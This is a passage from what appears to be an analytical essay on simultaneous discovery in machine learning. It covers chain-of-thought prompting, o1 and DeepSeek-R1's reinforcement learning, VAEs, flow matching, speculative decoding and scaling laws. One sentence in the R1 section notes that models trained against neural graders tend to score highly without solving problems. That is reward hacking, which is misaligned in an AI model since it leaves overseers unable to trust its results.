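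Someone could have produced good evidence for chain-of-thought prompting much sooner. The MultiArith test had been available since 2015, and written steps raised LaMDA's score on it from 7.6% to 45.0%. If the original GPT-3 was comparable on that test, a user with access could have run a few hundred problems with and without the steps in the summer of 2020 and found a large difference. Probably nobody both knew the trick and wanted to measure it. Players wanted a better game, and many researchers who might have run the test were trying to improve models by training them.

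The effect of one person's absence therefore depends on what that person contributed. If kleptid had never posted, the 4chan threads and blixt's advice would probably have spread the idea among enthusiasts at about the same time, and the Google paper might not have changed at all. Without Wei's paper, researchers could have waited longer for a broad test, even though the idea was already public.

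That second wait, for a broad comparison, might still have been fairly short. Nye's team had already put written steps into prompts, and Google had both LaMDA and access to GSM8K, so a colleague could have combined them within months. But no independent team is known to have published the same comparison, and after January 2022 nobody had a reason to repeat it from scratch. If the whole Google research group had been missing, it is hard to tell from the record who would have run the comparison, or when.

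### Dependence on a few large models

Everyone who found the prompting method after mid-2020 relied on a very large language model, and only a few companies had built one. The players and other early users had GPT-3. Wei's team used Google's LaMDA and later PaLM, and also tested OpenAI's models. Kojima and colleagues used mainly GPT-3 and PaLM. If GPT-3 and similar models had come out two years later, most of these people could not have made the discovery when they did.

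The results by model size support this. Written steps lowered the GSM8K scores of LaMDA, GPT-3 and PaLM models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. UL2, a Google model with 20 billion parameters, improved only from 4.1% to 4.4%. A player using a model this small in 2019 could have invented the same conversation and seen it fail. Gwern likewise says the effect appeared in GPT-3 but not in GPT-2.

The repeated discoveries are therefore weak evidence about whether the technique would have arrived without the companies that built these models. They are better evidence about whether it depended on any particular prompt writer, since thousands of users could try new wordings on the same few systems. A user who kept the trick private would have delayed it much less than a company that declined to build or release such a model, which could have delayed it for every user, at least until another company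 released one.

Chain-of-thought prompts have since become less important. *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that at the start of 2025 models reasoned step by step only when prompted, but that most new models came to do so without being prompted. Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2025), attributes the change to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, through which models learn to break problems into intermediate calculations.

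## Reasoning models after OpenAI's o1, when the method was not published

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a language model that it had trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI published o1's results but not its training method. This makes o1 a better test than RAG of whether a technique would arrive without its first publisher, because RAG's developers could read Google's papers. Just over four months after the announcement, two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, published their own methods within days of each other.

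Most of o1's ingredients were public before OpenAI announced it, and the announcement showed rivals that the approach worked, so o1 was never a secret in the way GCHQ's ciphers were.

### Public work before o1

STaR, which researchers at Stanford and Google published in March 2022, trains a language model on its own written reasoning. The model writes out step-by-step solutions to problems, and software keeps those that end in the right answer. If the model fails, it gets the correct answer as a hint and tries to write steps that lead there. The researchers then train the original model on the solutions they kept, and repeat the process. A model with 6 billion parameters reached 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, compared with 60.0% when they trained it on the answers alone. STaR already rewards reasoning that ends in a correct answer, but the model learns only from its successes, and the method does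 little to encourage longer reasoning.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (OpenAI, May 2023) compared two ways of grading mathematical solutions. OpenAI collected about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps to train one grader, and trained the other only on whether the final answer was correct. When a language model wrote 1,860 solutions to each problem, the step grader picked a correct one for 78% of the problems and the answer grader for 72%. The paper's first author, Hunter Lightman, later worked on o1.

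Two papers from the summer of 2024 studied the effect of spending more computation on each answer. *Large Language Monkeys*, published in July, reported that a model solved 15.9% of a set of software repairs with one attempt at each and 56% with 250, counting a repair as solved if any attempt passed the tests. In August, a team from Berkeley and Google DeepMind reported that a small model with extra computation could outperform one 14 times larger on problems that were not too hard for the smaller model. Neither paper used reinforcement learning to train a model to write longer reasoning.

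DeepSeek published the algorithm it would later use for R1, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in February 2024, seven months before o1. In that paper, GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%, so a reader could reasonably have concluded that reinforcement learning added only about five percentage points.

Other companies were probably exploring the same approach. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* describes combining language models with the kind of reinforcement learning used for Go as a "holy grail" for many leading laboratories. Sequoia, an investment firm, wrote this after o1 had succeeded and didn't name the laboratories.

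### What OpenAI revealed and what it hid

In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI disclosed that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning on o1's chain of thought. Its graphs showed that o1's accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose steadily with more computation during training and when answering. The computation was plotted on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain required multiplying it. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74% of the 2024 problems. The earlier GPT-4o solved 9% according to OpenAI's table, or 12% according to its text.

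OpenAI also said the model had learned to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and try another approach when the first failed. It published several chains of thought from o1-preview, the version it released that day, so rivals could see what successful reasoning looked like.

OpenAI withheld o1's training algorithm, training questions, scoring rules and amount of computation. It also hid the raw chains of thought from users and showed them a summary instead. Its stated reasons for hiding them were user experience, the option of monitoring the model's reasoning, and "competitive advantage". A rival with the full chains could have trained its own model to imitate them.

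Outside researchers debated several explanations for o1. One was that the system explored a tree of possible solutions, as Go programs do. Another was that a second model graded every step, as in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. A simpler one was that OpenAI rewarded correct answers and the model learned to search as it wrote. DeepSeek later reported trying tree search and step grading without much success, so it had not learned which method to use from OpenAI's announcement.

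The scaling results were probably more useful to DeepSeek. DeepSeek already had an algorithm that produced small gains, and OpenAI's graphs were evidence that the gains would continue with much more spending on training. This evidence removed much of the risk, though DeepSeek still had to find a recipe that worked.

### Releases in the following four months

DeepSeek released a preview of its reasoning model on 20 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement. Moonshot released its first reasoning model, k0-math, the same month, followed by k1 in December and k1.5 in January, according to the brokerage site Longport. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and The Decoder's *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi k1.5, China's next o1 competitor* (2025) was published the next day.

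| Date | Model | What the company disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | OpenAI o1-preview | Results, scaling graphs and sample reasoning |
| November 2024 | Moonshot k0-math | Results |
| November 2024 | DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | Results and visible reasoning |
| November 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview, from Alibaba's Qwen team | A downloadable model, but no full training method |
| December 2024 | OpenAI o1, full version | More results |
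| December 2024 | Google Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Visible reasoning |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | A downloadable model and the training method |
| January 2025 | Kimi k1.5 | The training method |

Google and Alibaba had working reasoning models by the end of 2024, though neither had published its full method. Several companies can therefore be using a technique that nobody has fully described in public.

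### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek built R1-Zero to find out whether a model could learn to reason through reinforcement learning without first studying human-written solutions. As Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeek-R1*, they started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model trained to continue text. Each training step then had four parts:

1. The model received 32 questions and wrote 16 attempts at each, or 512 in total. A template told it to put its reasoning before its answer, but not how to reason.
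2. Software scored every attempt by fixed rules. It compared a mathematical answer with the known one, or ran a program against test cases, and gave separate credit for following the required format.
3. It compared each attempt's score with the average for the same question.
4. It adjusted the model to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The comparison in the third part uses this formula:

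A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's scores) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Here r_i is the score of attempt i, and A_i determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that attempt. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A_i is about +1.7 for each correct attempt and about −0.6 for each wrong one. If only one attempt is correct, its A_i is about +3.9, so a rare success has a much larger effect. If all 16 are wrong, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

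An older algorithm, PPO, usually needs a second model of similar size to predict the score an unfinished answer will get. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves a lot of computation. To keep training stable, GRPO limits the credit for large changes in an attempt's probability and penalizes the model for drifting from an earlier copy of itself. DeepSeek replaced that copy every 400 steps. It also avoided using another neural network as the grader for reasoning tasks, because models trained against such graders tend to get high scores without solving the problem.

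R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. It reached 86.7% when researchers took the most common answer from several attempts. These figures come from the revised paper, while the January 2025 version gave 71.0% for a single attempt. Guo and colleagues report a jump in accuracy and answer length after 8,200 steps, when they doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens. The model also began to check its work and reconsider its approach, much as OpenAI had described for o1.

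This method requires a starting model that sometimes succeeds. If a model solves a problem 15.6% of the time, a group of 16 attempts has a 93% chance of containing at least one success. If it solves the problem once in a thousand attempts, the chance is under 2%. Several companies may have developed reasoning models in the same few months partly because their base models had recently become good enough, just as chain-of-thought prompting had depended on large enough models.

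R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek began with thousands of readable worked examples and alternated reinforcement learning with ordinary training. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, only slightly more than R1-Zero. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 beat o1 on 5 of 11 benchmarks, according to DeepLearning.AI's *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*.

### Kimi k1.5 and what the two methods share

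Moonshot reported 77.5% on the AIME for Kimi k1.5. In training, it too had the model write several answers to a question, scored them and compared each score with the group average. Neither company used tree search, a grader for individual steps or a second model to predict scores. The methods otherwise differed a good deal.

| | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Kimi k1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation after pre-training | None | Ordinary training, including a small set of long worked solutions |
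| Scoring of mathematical answers | Fixed rules | A trained model that compares the answer with the known one |
| Comparison within a group | Difference from the average, divided by the standard deviation | Difference from the average |
| Length of reasoning | Up to 65,536 tokens | Up to about 128,000 tokens, with a penalty for unnecessary length |
| Material | Text | Text and images |

Moonshot also saved unfinished reasoning and continued it in a later training step, so that a few very long answers did not delay the rest. Whether the two recipes count as a simultaneous discovery depends on how the discovery is defined. Both showed that reinforcement learning on final answers produces long, effective reasoning, but only R1-Zero showed that a base model can learn this without worked examples.

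### How independent the companies were

Both companies knew from o1 that reinforcement learning could produce such a large improvement. They may still have developed their training methods independently, since OpenAI had not published its own. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote in January 2025 that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. This is good evidence because OpenAI had little to gain from crediting a competitor, but Chen did not say which ideas he meant.

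The dates also suggest that DeepSeek had done some of the work before September. It had published GRPO in February, and ten weeks would have been a short time to build its November preview from scratch. But R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, part of a model family released in December 2024, so the main training run probably took place after OpenAI's announcement. DeepSeek may have had the right algorithm in early 2024 and decided to use it on this scale only after seeing OpenAI's results.

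It is harder to judge whether DeepSeek and Moonshot worked independently of each other. Neither could have built a model from the other's January paper in a few days. But Moonshot could have read about GRPO nearly a year earlier, and anyone could study the reasoning of DeepSeek's November preview. Both companies could also draw on STaR, the summer papers about extra computation and OpenAI's scaling graphs. Their papers, published so close together, are therefore evidence that a capable company could find the method quickly in late 2024, but weaker evidence than two discoveries made without o1 would be.

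### The allegation that DeepSeek trained on OpenAI's outputs

A company can also catch up by distillation, training one model on another's answers. Soon after R1's release, David Sacks, the US president's adviser on AI, claimed there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. He gave no details, according to Fortune (2025). Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work* reports that OpenAI told the Financial Times it had proof. In its public statement, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI suddenly thinks intellectual property theft is not cool, actually*, OpenAI said that companies based in China and elsewhere were constantly trying to distil American models, but it did not name DeepSeek.

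DeepSeek answered the allegation during peer review of its R1 paper, which Nature published in September 2025. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its base model had been trained on AI-generated text from the web. In the revised paper, Guo and colleagues write that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly. They say they did not deliberately add such text in the last phase of pre-training.

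Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found DeepSeek's denial as convincing as a publication could make it. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who refereed the paper, told Scientific American that he couldn't be completely sure, but that other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 suggested DeepSeek would not have needed OpenAI's examples. These replications are good evidence that the method works, but they can't rule out that DeepSeek used the examples anyway. The most direct way to check would be to examine DeepSeek's training data, which it has not published.

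OpenAI made more detailed accusations in a memo to American lawmakers in February 2026. OpenAI claimed that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had hidden their identity by reaching its models through other companies, and that employees had written code to collect the outputs automatically, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of unfairly extracting results from US AI models*. But the memo was mainly about the successor to R1. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Accusations later that year, described in Ruberry (2026), *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, and International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026), also do not show how DeepSeek or Moonshot made its January 2025 model. Moonshot has denied distilling OpenAI's models.

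If DeepSeek needed answers from o1 itself, R1 could not have existed without o1. If it benefited only from ChatGPT answers already on the web, then o1 and R1 both drew on OpenAI's earlier models, which would have existed even if OpenAI had never built o1. The first possibility is less likely for R1-Zero, because OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning and R1-Zero learned its long reasoning from scores after pre-training, not from worked examples. The case of R1 is less clear, because DeepSeek did train it on examples.

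### How long the method stayed exclusive

OpenAI had the only prominent public reasoning model for about two months. No other company published a method with comparable results until 20 January 2025. That was 130 days after OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, but only about six weeks after it released the full version in early December.

These periods start from the announcements, not from the discovery itself. Reuters reported on a reasoning project at OpenAI called Q* in November 2023, and in July 2024 it reported that the project, now called Strawberry, was still under way. Strawberry became o1. If OpenAI already had the essential method in November 2023, it kept the method to itself for about 14 months, but the company has not said when it found it. Those reports may also have prompted rivals to start work before they saw o1.

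Once DeepSeek had published its method, any company with a strong base model could afford to try it. DeepSeek put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model, Scientific American reports. Sun said that almost all research on reinforcement learning in language models in 2025 might have drawn on R1 in some way.

### Laboratories that publish less

Google researchers published REALM, LaMDA and the main work on chain-of-thought prompting, but the company has since become more cautious about publishing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced new rules, including a six-month embargo on some papers and several approvals before publication, according to Investing.com's *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). The newspaper's sources included seven current and former DeepMind scientists,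 according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

A six-month embargo is longer than the 130 days DeepSeek took to publish a rival to o1. If a DeepMind team had finished a paper on the same method in October 2024 and had to hold it until April 2025, it would have appeared three months after R1 and k1.5, and a historian would probably have taken it for a follow-up. If the team had read DeepSeek's paper and decided not to publish, the historian would have counted one fewer discoverer. In both cases, the publication dates would give the wrong gap between the first and second discoveries.

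When a company keeps a method secret, its rivals keep working on the problem, which makes duplicate discoveries more common. But if the rivals also keep quiet, the technique may appear to have only one discoverer, or may not appear in the record at all. Without papers, there are no drafts or citations to show who had the idea first, and a company that learned a method from a new employee can look like an independent discoverer.

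People at the leading laboratories think such leaks are common. In *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, Albergotti (2026) asked them whether secrecy slows progress, and they tended to reply that researchers change companies so quickly that the work might as well be published. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, disagreed. He regretted that commercial pressure keeps companies from sharing some research, and thought their growing secrecy was one of the limits on how fast AI could advance.

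Of the people who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 60% went to three direct competitors: 25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to Zeki, which tracks researchers' careers (Fortune, 2026). The figures don't show which ideas those people took with them. If they took many, secrecy delays rivals less than Hassabis believes, but similar methods at different companies are also less likely to be independent discoveries.

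## Other machine-learning techniques, duplicated and unduplicated

A test of whether techniques would arrive without their first publishers is fairer if it includes techniques that came late or from only one team, not just those that several teams worked on, such as retrieval, tool use, chain-of-thought prompting and reasoning models. Variational autoencoders, flow matching and speculative decoding each had two or three apparent discoverers within about nine weeks, but diffusion models, the transformer and a correction to the accepted advice on model size did not.

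### Variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder learns to generate data such as images. An encoder network describes each image by a mean, μ, and a spread, σ, for each of a few hidden numbers. A decoder network then rebuilds the image from values drawn at random from that range. To train the encoder, a program has to calculate how a small change in μ or σ would affect the result, which is difficult when the result depends on a random draw. The solution is to take the randomness from outside the network:

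z = μ + σ × ε

Here ε is noise from a fixed bell curve. If μ is 2, σ is 0.5 and ε is 1.2, then z is 2.6, and raising μ by 0.1 with the same ε raises z to 2.7. Ordinary training methods can then adjust both networks together.

Kingma and Welling published the variational autoencoder in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* on 20 December 2013. Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra followed 27 days later with *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models* (2014), which presents a version that stacks several layers of hidden numbers. Each paper describes the other team's work as independent or simultaneous. These are the teams' own accounts, but 27 days would have been very little time to develop, test and write up a copy.

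The teams did have sources in common. Kingma and Welling cite an October 2013 paper on a related autoencoder for yes-or-no hidden variables, and Daan Wierstra co-wrote that paper and the one with Rezende. Both teams also compared their results with the wake-sleep algorithm of 1995, which already used a recognition network like the encoder. A third team, Tim Salimans and David Knowles, had come close in 2013, using a similar trick for a narrower class of models.

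The two teams finished within a month of each other, so losing either would have delayed the method by a few weeks at most. But the method could have come much earlier. Rezende and colleagues trace their rules for Gaussian noise to theorems from 1958 and 1964, and note that few people seemed to use them.

### Flow matching and its two twins

A flow model generates an image by gradually moving random noise towards something that looks like real data. A neural network supplies the velocity at each moment. Earlier versions, called continuous normalizing flows, took a lot of compute to train because each training step had to simulate the whole path between noise and data.

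Flow matching avoids the simulation. In its simplest form, it draws a straight line from a noise sample x₀ to a real image x₁:

x_t = (1 − t) × x₀ + t × x₁

The velocity along this line is x₁ − x₀ at every t from 0 to 1, and the network learns to predict it from the intermediate point. For a single pixel that starts at 1 and should end at 5, the point at t = 0.25 is 2 and the correct velocity is 4. Many such lines pass through the same point, so the network learns their average velocity.

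Three teams published versions of flow matching in the autumn of 2022. Xingchao Liu and colleagues posted rectified flow on 7 September, Michael Albergo and Eric Vanden-Eijnden posted stochastic interpolants on 30 September, and Lipman, Chen and colleagues posted *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* on 6 October. Lipman and colleagues describe the other two as concurrent work that arrived at similar training objectives.

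The team's own history supports this, as they were evidently working on the problem before either rival published. Lipman had co-written two earlier attempts to train flows without simulation, in 2021 and July 2022. The first needed integrals that were hard to estimate for large images, and the second gave biased results when trained on small batches.

All three teams could build on continuous normalizing flows, which *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) dates to 2018, and on the recent success of diffusion models. Lipman and colleagues took inspiration from a method for training diffusion models. They acknowledge that one of their main theorems also follows from a 2021 result by Stefano Peluchetti. They trained the same network on small ImageNet pictures with different methods. On a measure of image quality where lower is better, flow matching scored 14.45 and a standard diffusion method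 scored 17.36. Flow matching also needed about half as many steps to produce an image.

A historian could count one, two or three discoverers, depending on which later paper they relied on. *Distribution estimation via Flow Matching with Lipschitz guarantees* (2025) credits only Lipman's team with introducing flow matching, while *FLOWR* (2025), on designing drug-like molecules, cites all three teams for a single framework. *Image Generation Models* (2026) treats rectified flow and flow matching as similar methods that assume different paths.

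### Speculative decoding

A large language model normally needs a full pass through its network for every token it writes. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. It accepts a drafted token with probability

min(1, p ÷ q)

where p is the probability the large model gives that token and q is the probability the small model gave it. After a rejection, the system draws a replacement from a corrected distribution, so the text has exactly the same statistical properties as if the large model had written it alone.

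Yaniv Leviathan, Matan Kalman and Yossi Matias of Google published the method on 30 November 2022, in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*. Charlie Chen and colleagues at DeepMind published the same acceptance rule on 2 February 2023. Google reported that a model with 11 billion parameters generated text two to three times as fast with the method, and DeepMind reported two to two and a half times as fast for a model with 70 billion. The Google team later called DeepMind's work an independent implementation. This is fairly good evidence that it was independent, because the Google team had nothing to gain by sharing the credit.

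Still, this is the weakest of the three cases. Nine weeks is long enough to implement a method that needs no change to the large model, and Alphabet owned both laboratories. Their methods also shared a precursor, blockwise parallel decoding, a 2018 Google method in which a model predicts several tokens ahead and then checks its predictions.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion models had the opposite history. A diffusion model trains on images with different amounts of random noise added, learning to remove a little of the noise at a time. It produces a new image by starting from pure noise and repeating this step. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed the method in March 2015, but Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel did not get image quality that rivalled the best competing methods until June 2020.

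The idea was public during those five years, but few researchers pursued it, probably because generative adversarial networks, introduced in 2014, made better-looking images. They also made each image in one pass, while a diffusion model needed hundreds or thousands. The 2015 date is therefore a poor guide to when the technique became useful.

Score-based modelling is a partial twin. In July 2019 Yang Song and Stefano Ermon trained a network to estimate the score, the direction in which a noisy image should change to become more probable. If an image x has become x + σε, where ε is random noise and σ its strength, the score given the original image is

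−ε ÷ σ

A network that predicts the noise therefore also predicts the score, apart from a known scaling factor. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and others showed in November 2020 that the two methods fit into one mathematical framework.

Score matching came from statistics, where it dates to 2005, so Song and Ermon's approach might have led to modern image generators even without the 2015 paper. But Ho and colleagues built directly on that paper as well as on Song and Ermon's work. The 2015 paper could also have influenced Song and Ermon, since it had been public for four years.

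### The mistaken advice on model size

A developer with a fixed amount of computing power can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (January 2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised putting most of any increase in computation into more parameters. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (March 2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that developers should increase parameters and tokens in equal proportion.

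| With 100 times the computation | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | about 29 times as many | about 3.5 times as much |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 10 times as many | 10 times as much |

To test the new advice, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with roughly the same computation as its earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text instead of 300 billion. It scored 67.5% on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 60% for Gopher, and was cheaper to run.

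Hoffmann's team blamed the error partly on the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the model is. Developers usually lower it gradually during training, and a model improves noticeably near the end of this schedule. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for short and long training, so models that stopped early looked worse than they would have with a schedule that matched their training length. This made the amount of text needed at small budgets seem larger than it was, so the amount seemed to grow more slowly with budget than it does.

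This diagnosis was partly mistaken. In 2024 Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced both sets of results and found that the schedule mattered little. The results differed mainly because Kaplan's team had left out the computation in the model's last layer, used too long a warm-up period for small models, and not adjusted the training settings to each model's size. The advice to increase text and parameters equally still held.

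Cost alone does not explain why the error went uncorrected for 26 months. Hoffmann's team trained more than 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters, but Porian's team could show the discrepancy using models with less than a billion. Several companies could have afforded to train models of that smaller size in 2020.

They probably had no reason to look, because every larger model was better than the last and the advice seemed to work. OpenAI's GPT-3, AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1, DeepMind's Gopher and a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA ranged from 175 billion to 530 billion parameters, yet all used between 270 billion and 300 billion tokens. None of the developers used these models to test the alternative, a smaller model trained on more tokens, so their apparent agreement didn't confirm the advice. To find the error, somebody had to use computing power on a smaller model when everyone expected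 a larger one to do better.

No other team is known to have published the correction before Hoffmann's, although a company could have found it and kept it secret. The whole field, including Hoffmann's team, took 26 months to correct the error. Without that team the error would have lasted longer, but there is no evidence of how much longer.

### Whether the transformer had a twin

Before the transformer, most translation systems used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and so couldn't make full use of chips that do many calculations at once. Many also used attention, introduced in 2014, which lets a network draw on the most relevant words. In June 2017 Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google dropped the recurrent part and built the transformer entirely from layers of attention and simple feed-forward networks.

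Five weeks before "Attention Is All You Need", Jonas Gehring and colleagues at Facebook published a fast translation network that also dropped recurrence. It used convolutions, which combine neighbouring words, and kept attention as a supplement. The two papers are a multiple if the discovery is a fast translation network without recurrence, but no independent duplicate is known if it is a network built mainly from self-attention. Earlier papers had used self-attention for smaller tasks.

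In 2017, the transformer and the convolutional system were alternatives for translation, but today's language models descend from the transformer. Without the Google team, other researchers might have reached self-attention from the same earlier papers, or might have spent some years improving convolutions. The lack of an independent duplicate is weak evidence that rivals were far behind, as it is for other techniques with no known duplicate.

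### What the duplicated techniques had in common

| Technique | First publication | Closest separate work | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | December 2013 | Same method, January 2014 | 27 days |
| Flow matching | September 2022 | Two similar methods, September and October 2022 | 23 and 29 days |
| Speculative decoding | November 2022 | Same method, February 2023 | 64 days |
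| Diffusion models | March 2015 | Score-based modelling, July 2019 | 4 years 4 months |
| Corrected advice on model size | March 2022 | None known | Unknown |
| Transformer | June 2017 | Convolutional substitute, May 2017 | No exact twin |

The three duplicated techniques addressed problems that people in the field already complained about: unreliable training with hidden variables, simulation that took too much computation, and slow text generation. By contrast, hardly anyone knew that the advice on model size was wrong.

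Tests also required few resources. Kingma and Welling could process a million training examples in 20 to 40 minutes on an ordinary processor. Researchers could try flow matching on a two-dimensional checkerboard pattern before moving to photographs, and speculative decoding worked with existing language models.

Each technique also followed soon after work that made it easier or more useful. Flow matching followed the success of diffusion models, and speculative decoding followed the spread of very large language models. The variational autoencoder fits this pattern less well because its mathematics was old, although researchers had only recently developed ways to apply similar statistical methods to very large datasets.

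Techniques that meet these conditions are not always discovered twice. The transformer addressed a well-known problem with a recent idea, and its smaller version took 12 hours to train on eight graphics processors. Sohl-Dickstein's team could test diffusion on small images in 2015, but few other groups pursued it for years. Researchers may not test a technique that looks unpromising, even when testing it is easy.

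### What a representative sample would need

The six techniques in the table were chosen to include three with close duplicates and three without, so the even split is not an estimate of how common duplication is. All six are also famous, and the table leaves out the many minor techniques whose history nobody has studied.

Researchers who wanted a proper sample would draw techniques at random from a list made without regard to twins, such as every training method in a widely used software library on a given date. They would have to define each technique before looking for its twins, because a definition chosen afterwards can create or remove one, as the transformer shows. They would then search published papers, rejected submissions, theses, code and company records for second discoverers, and ask teams that had abandoned a technique for the date they began work on it. If 30 of 100 sampled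 techniques had twins, the true share of techniques on the list with twins would probably lie between 21% and 39%.

Searching papers for the phrase "concurrent work" would be much easier, but it would repeat the original mistake by finding only duplicated techniques. Even the proper sample would omit ideas that nobody has had yet. And as the calculations on observed gaps showed, researchers can infer little about delay from the share of techniques that were duplicated unless they also know how quickly rivals heard about the first publication.

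### How research attention has narrowed

A rate from the 2010s might not apply now, because researchers have moved towards the same subjects. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, studied 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. They used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly papers were spread over keywords. It is 0 if every keyword is equally common and approaches 1 if a few keywords account for nearly all uses. The coefficient barely changed until 2017, when the transformer was published, and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in eight years.

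AI's share of the papers rose from 40% to over 55% in the same period. Lu and colleagues also identified 918,862 moves by researchers between subfields, 54% of them into AI. Mid-career researchers who were fairly well established were the most likely to move.

If more people work on the same questions, popular techniques should be discovered independently more often, and losing any one team should matter less. Unpopular techniques may have fewer people looking for them, so losing one researcher could matter more. The average rate of duplication could rise while delays for neglected ideas grew longer.

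Lu and colleagues argue that this has already begun to use up the field's supply of ideas. They count a noun as a new idea when it first appears in at least ten papers a year for two years in a row. The number of new ideas rose sharply after AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, and again after the transformer. Both increases faded, and the number of ideas in use fell more steeply after the second. They say too few years have passed since 2022 to draw a firm conclusion.

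Nouns are a crude measure of ideas, though. Counting them can miss a new idea named with familiar words, such as speculative decoding, and can treat a new product name as an idea. A smaller share of papers also doesn't necessarily mean fewer people. If AI's share rose from 40% to 55%, the share of other papers would fall from 60% to 45%, but their number would still grow if the total rose by more than a third. The study is good evidence that attention has become more concentrated, but it didn't measure how often teams duplicate one another.

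### An idea proposed by an AI system and published by people

AI systems may also become second discoverers. The AI Scientist, a system released in 2024 by Sakana AI and university researchers, uses language models to propose machine-learning research, run experiments and write papers. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Finds A Way* that it produced hundreds of papers in a week. One proposed studying grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to handle new examples long after it has memorised its training data. The paper suggested tracking the network's complexity, measured by the length of its shortest possible description.

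Months later, Branton DeMoss and colleagues published *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*. Dharna and colleagues say it independently explored effectively the same idea "in more depth and with better execution". Jeff Clune, who worked on The AI Scientist and co-wrote *AI Finds A Way*, suggested that the system and the researchers converged because they drew on the same literature.

That explanation is plausible because Ziming Liu and colleagues had already published the connection in *Grokking as Compression* in October 2023. The AI-written paper was also public before DeMoss's appeared, so the dates alone do not establish independence. One match among hundreds of proposals is not very surprising. If each of 300 proposals had a 1% chance of resembling a later human paper, the chance of at least one match would be 95%.

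As in the early history of chain-of-thought prompting, having the idea and demonstrating it were separate contributions. Systems like this could make ideas much less likely to depend on one person. But hundreds of proposals are of little use until somebody picks out the good ones and tests them properly, and in this case people still did the more convincing work.

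## Estimates of the delay from one missing contributor

A missing contributor can delay the idea for a technique, a convincing demonstration of it, an implementation others can use, or its wide adoption. These delays can differ by years, so an estimate means little unless it specifies which delay it covers.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) took about seven years to go through all four stages. In RLHF, people rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and reinforcement learning trains the first model to write answers that the second scores highly. Christiano (2023) describes his part in this history in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He first wrote about the approach in 2015, and published a successful first project after joining OpenAI full-time in 2017. A team under Geoffrey Irving completed a version for language models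 in 2019. Christiano later took over that team, which improved the method until it seemed ready for products. Wide adoption came with ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022.

If nobody had worked on RLHF until companies wanted it for chatbots, the first demonstration might have come three or more years later than it did, but the chatbots might have arrived only slightly late.

### The dispute over human feedback

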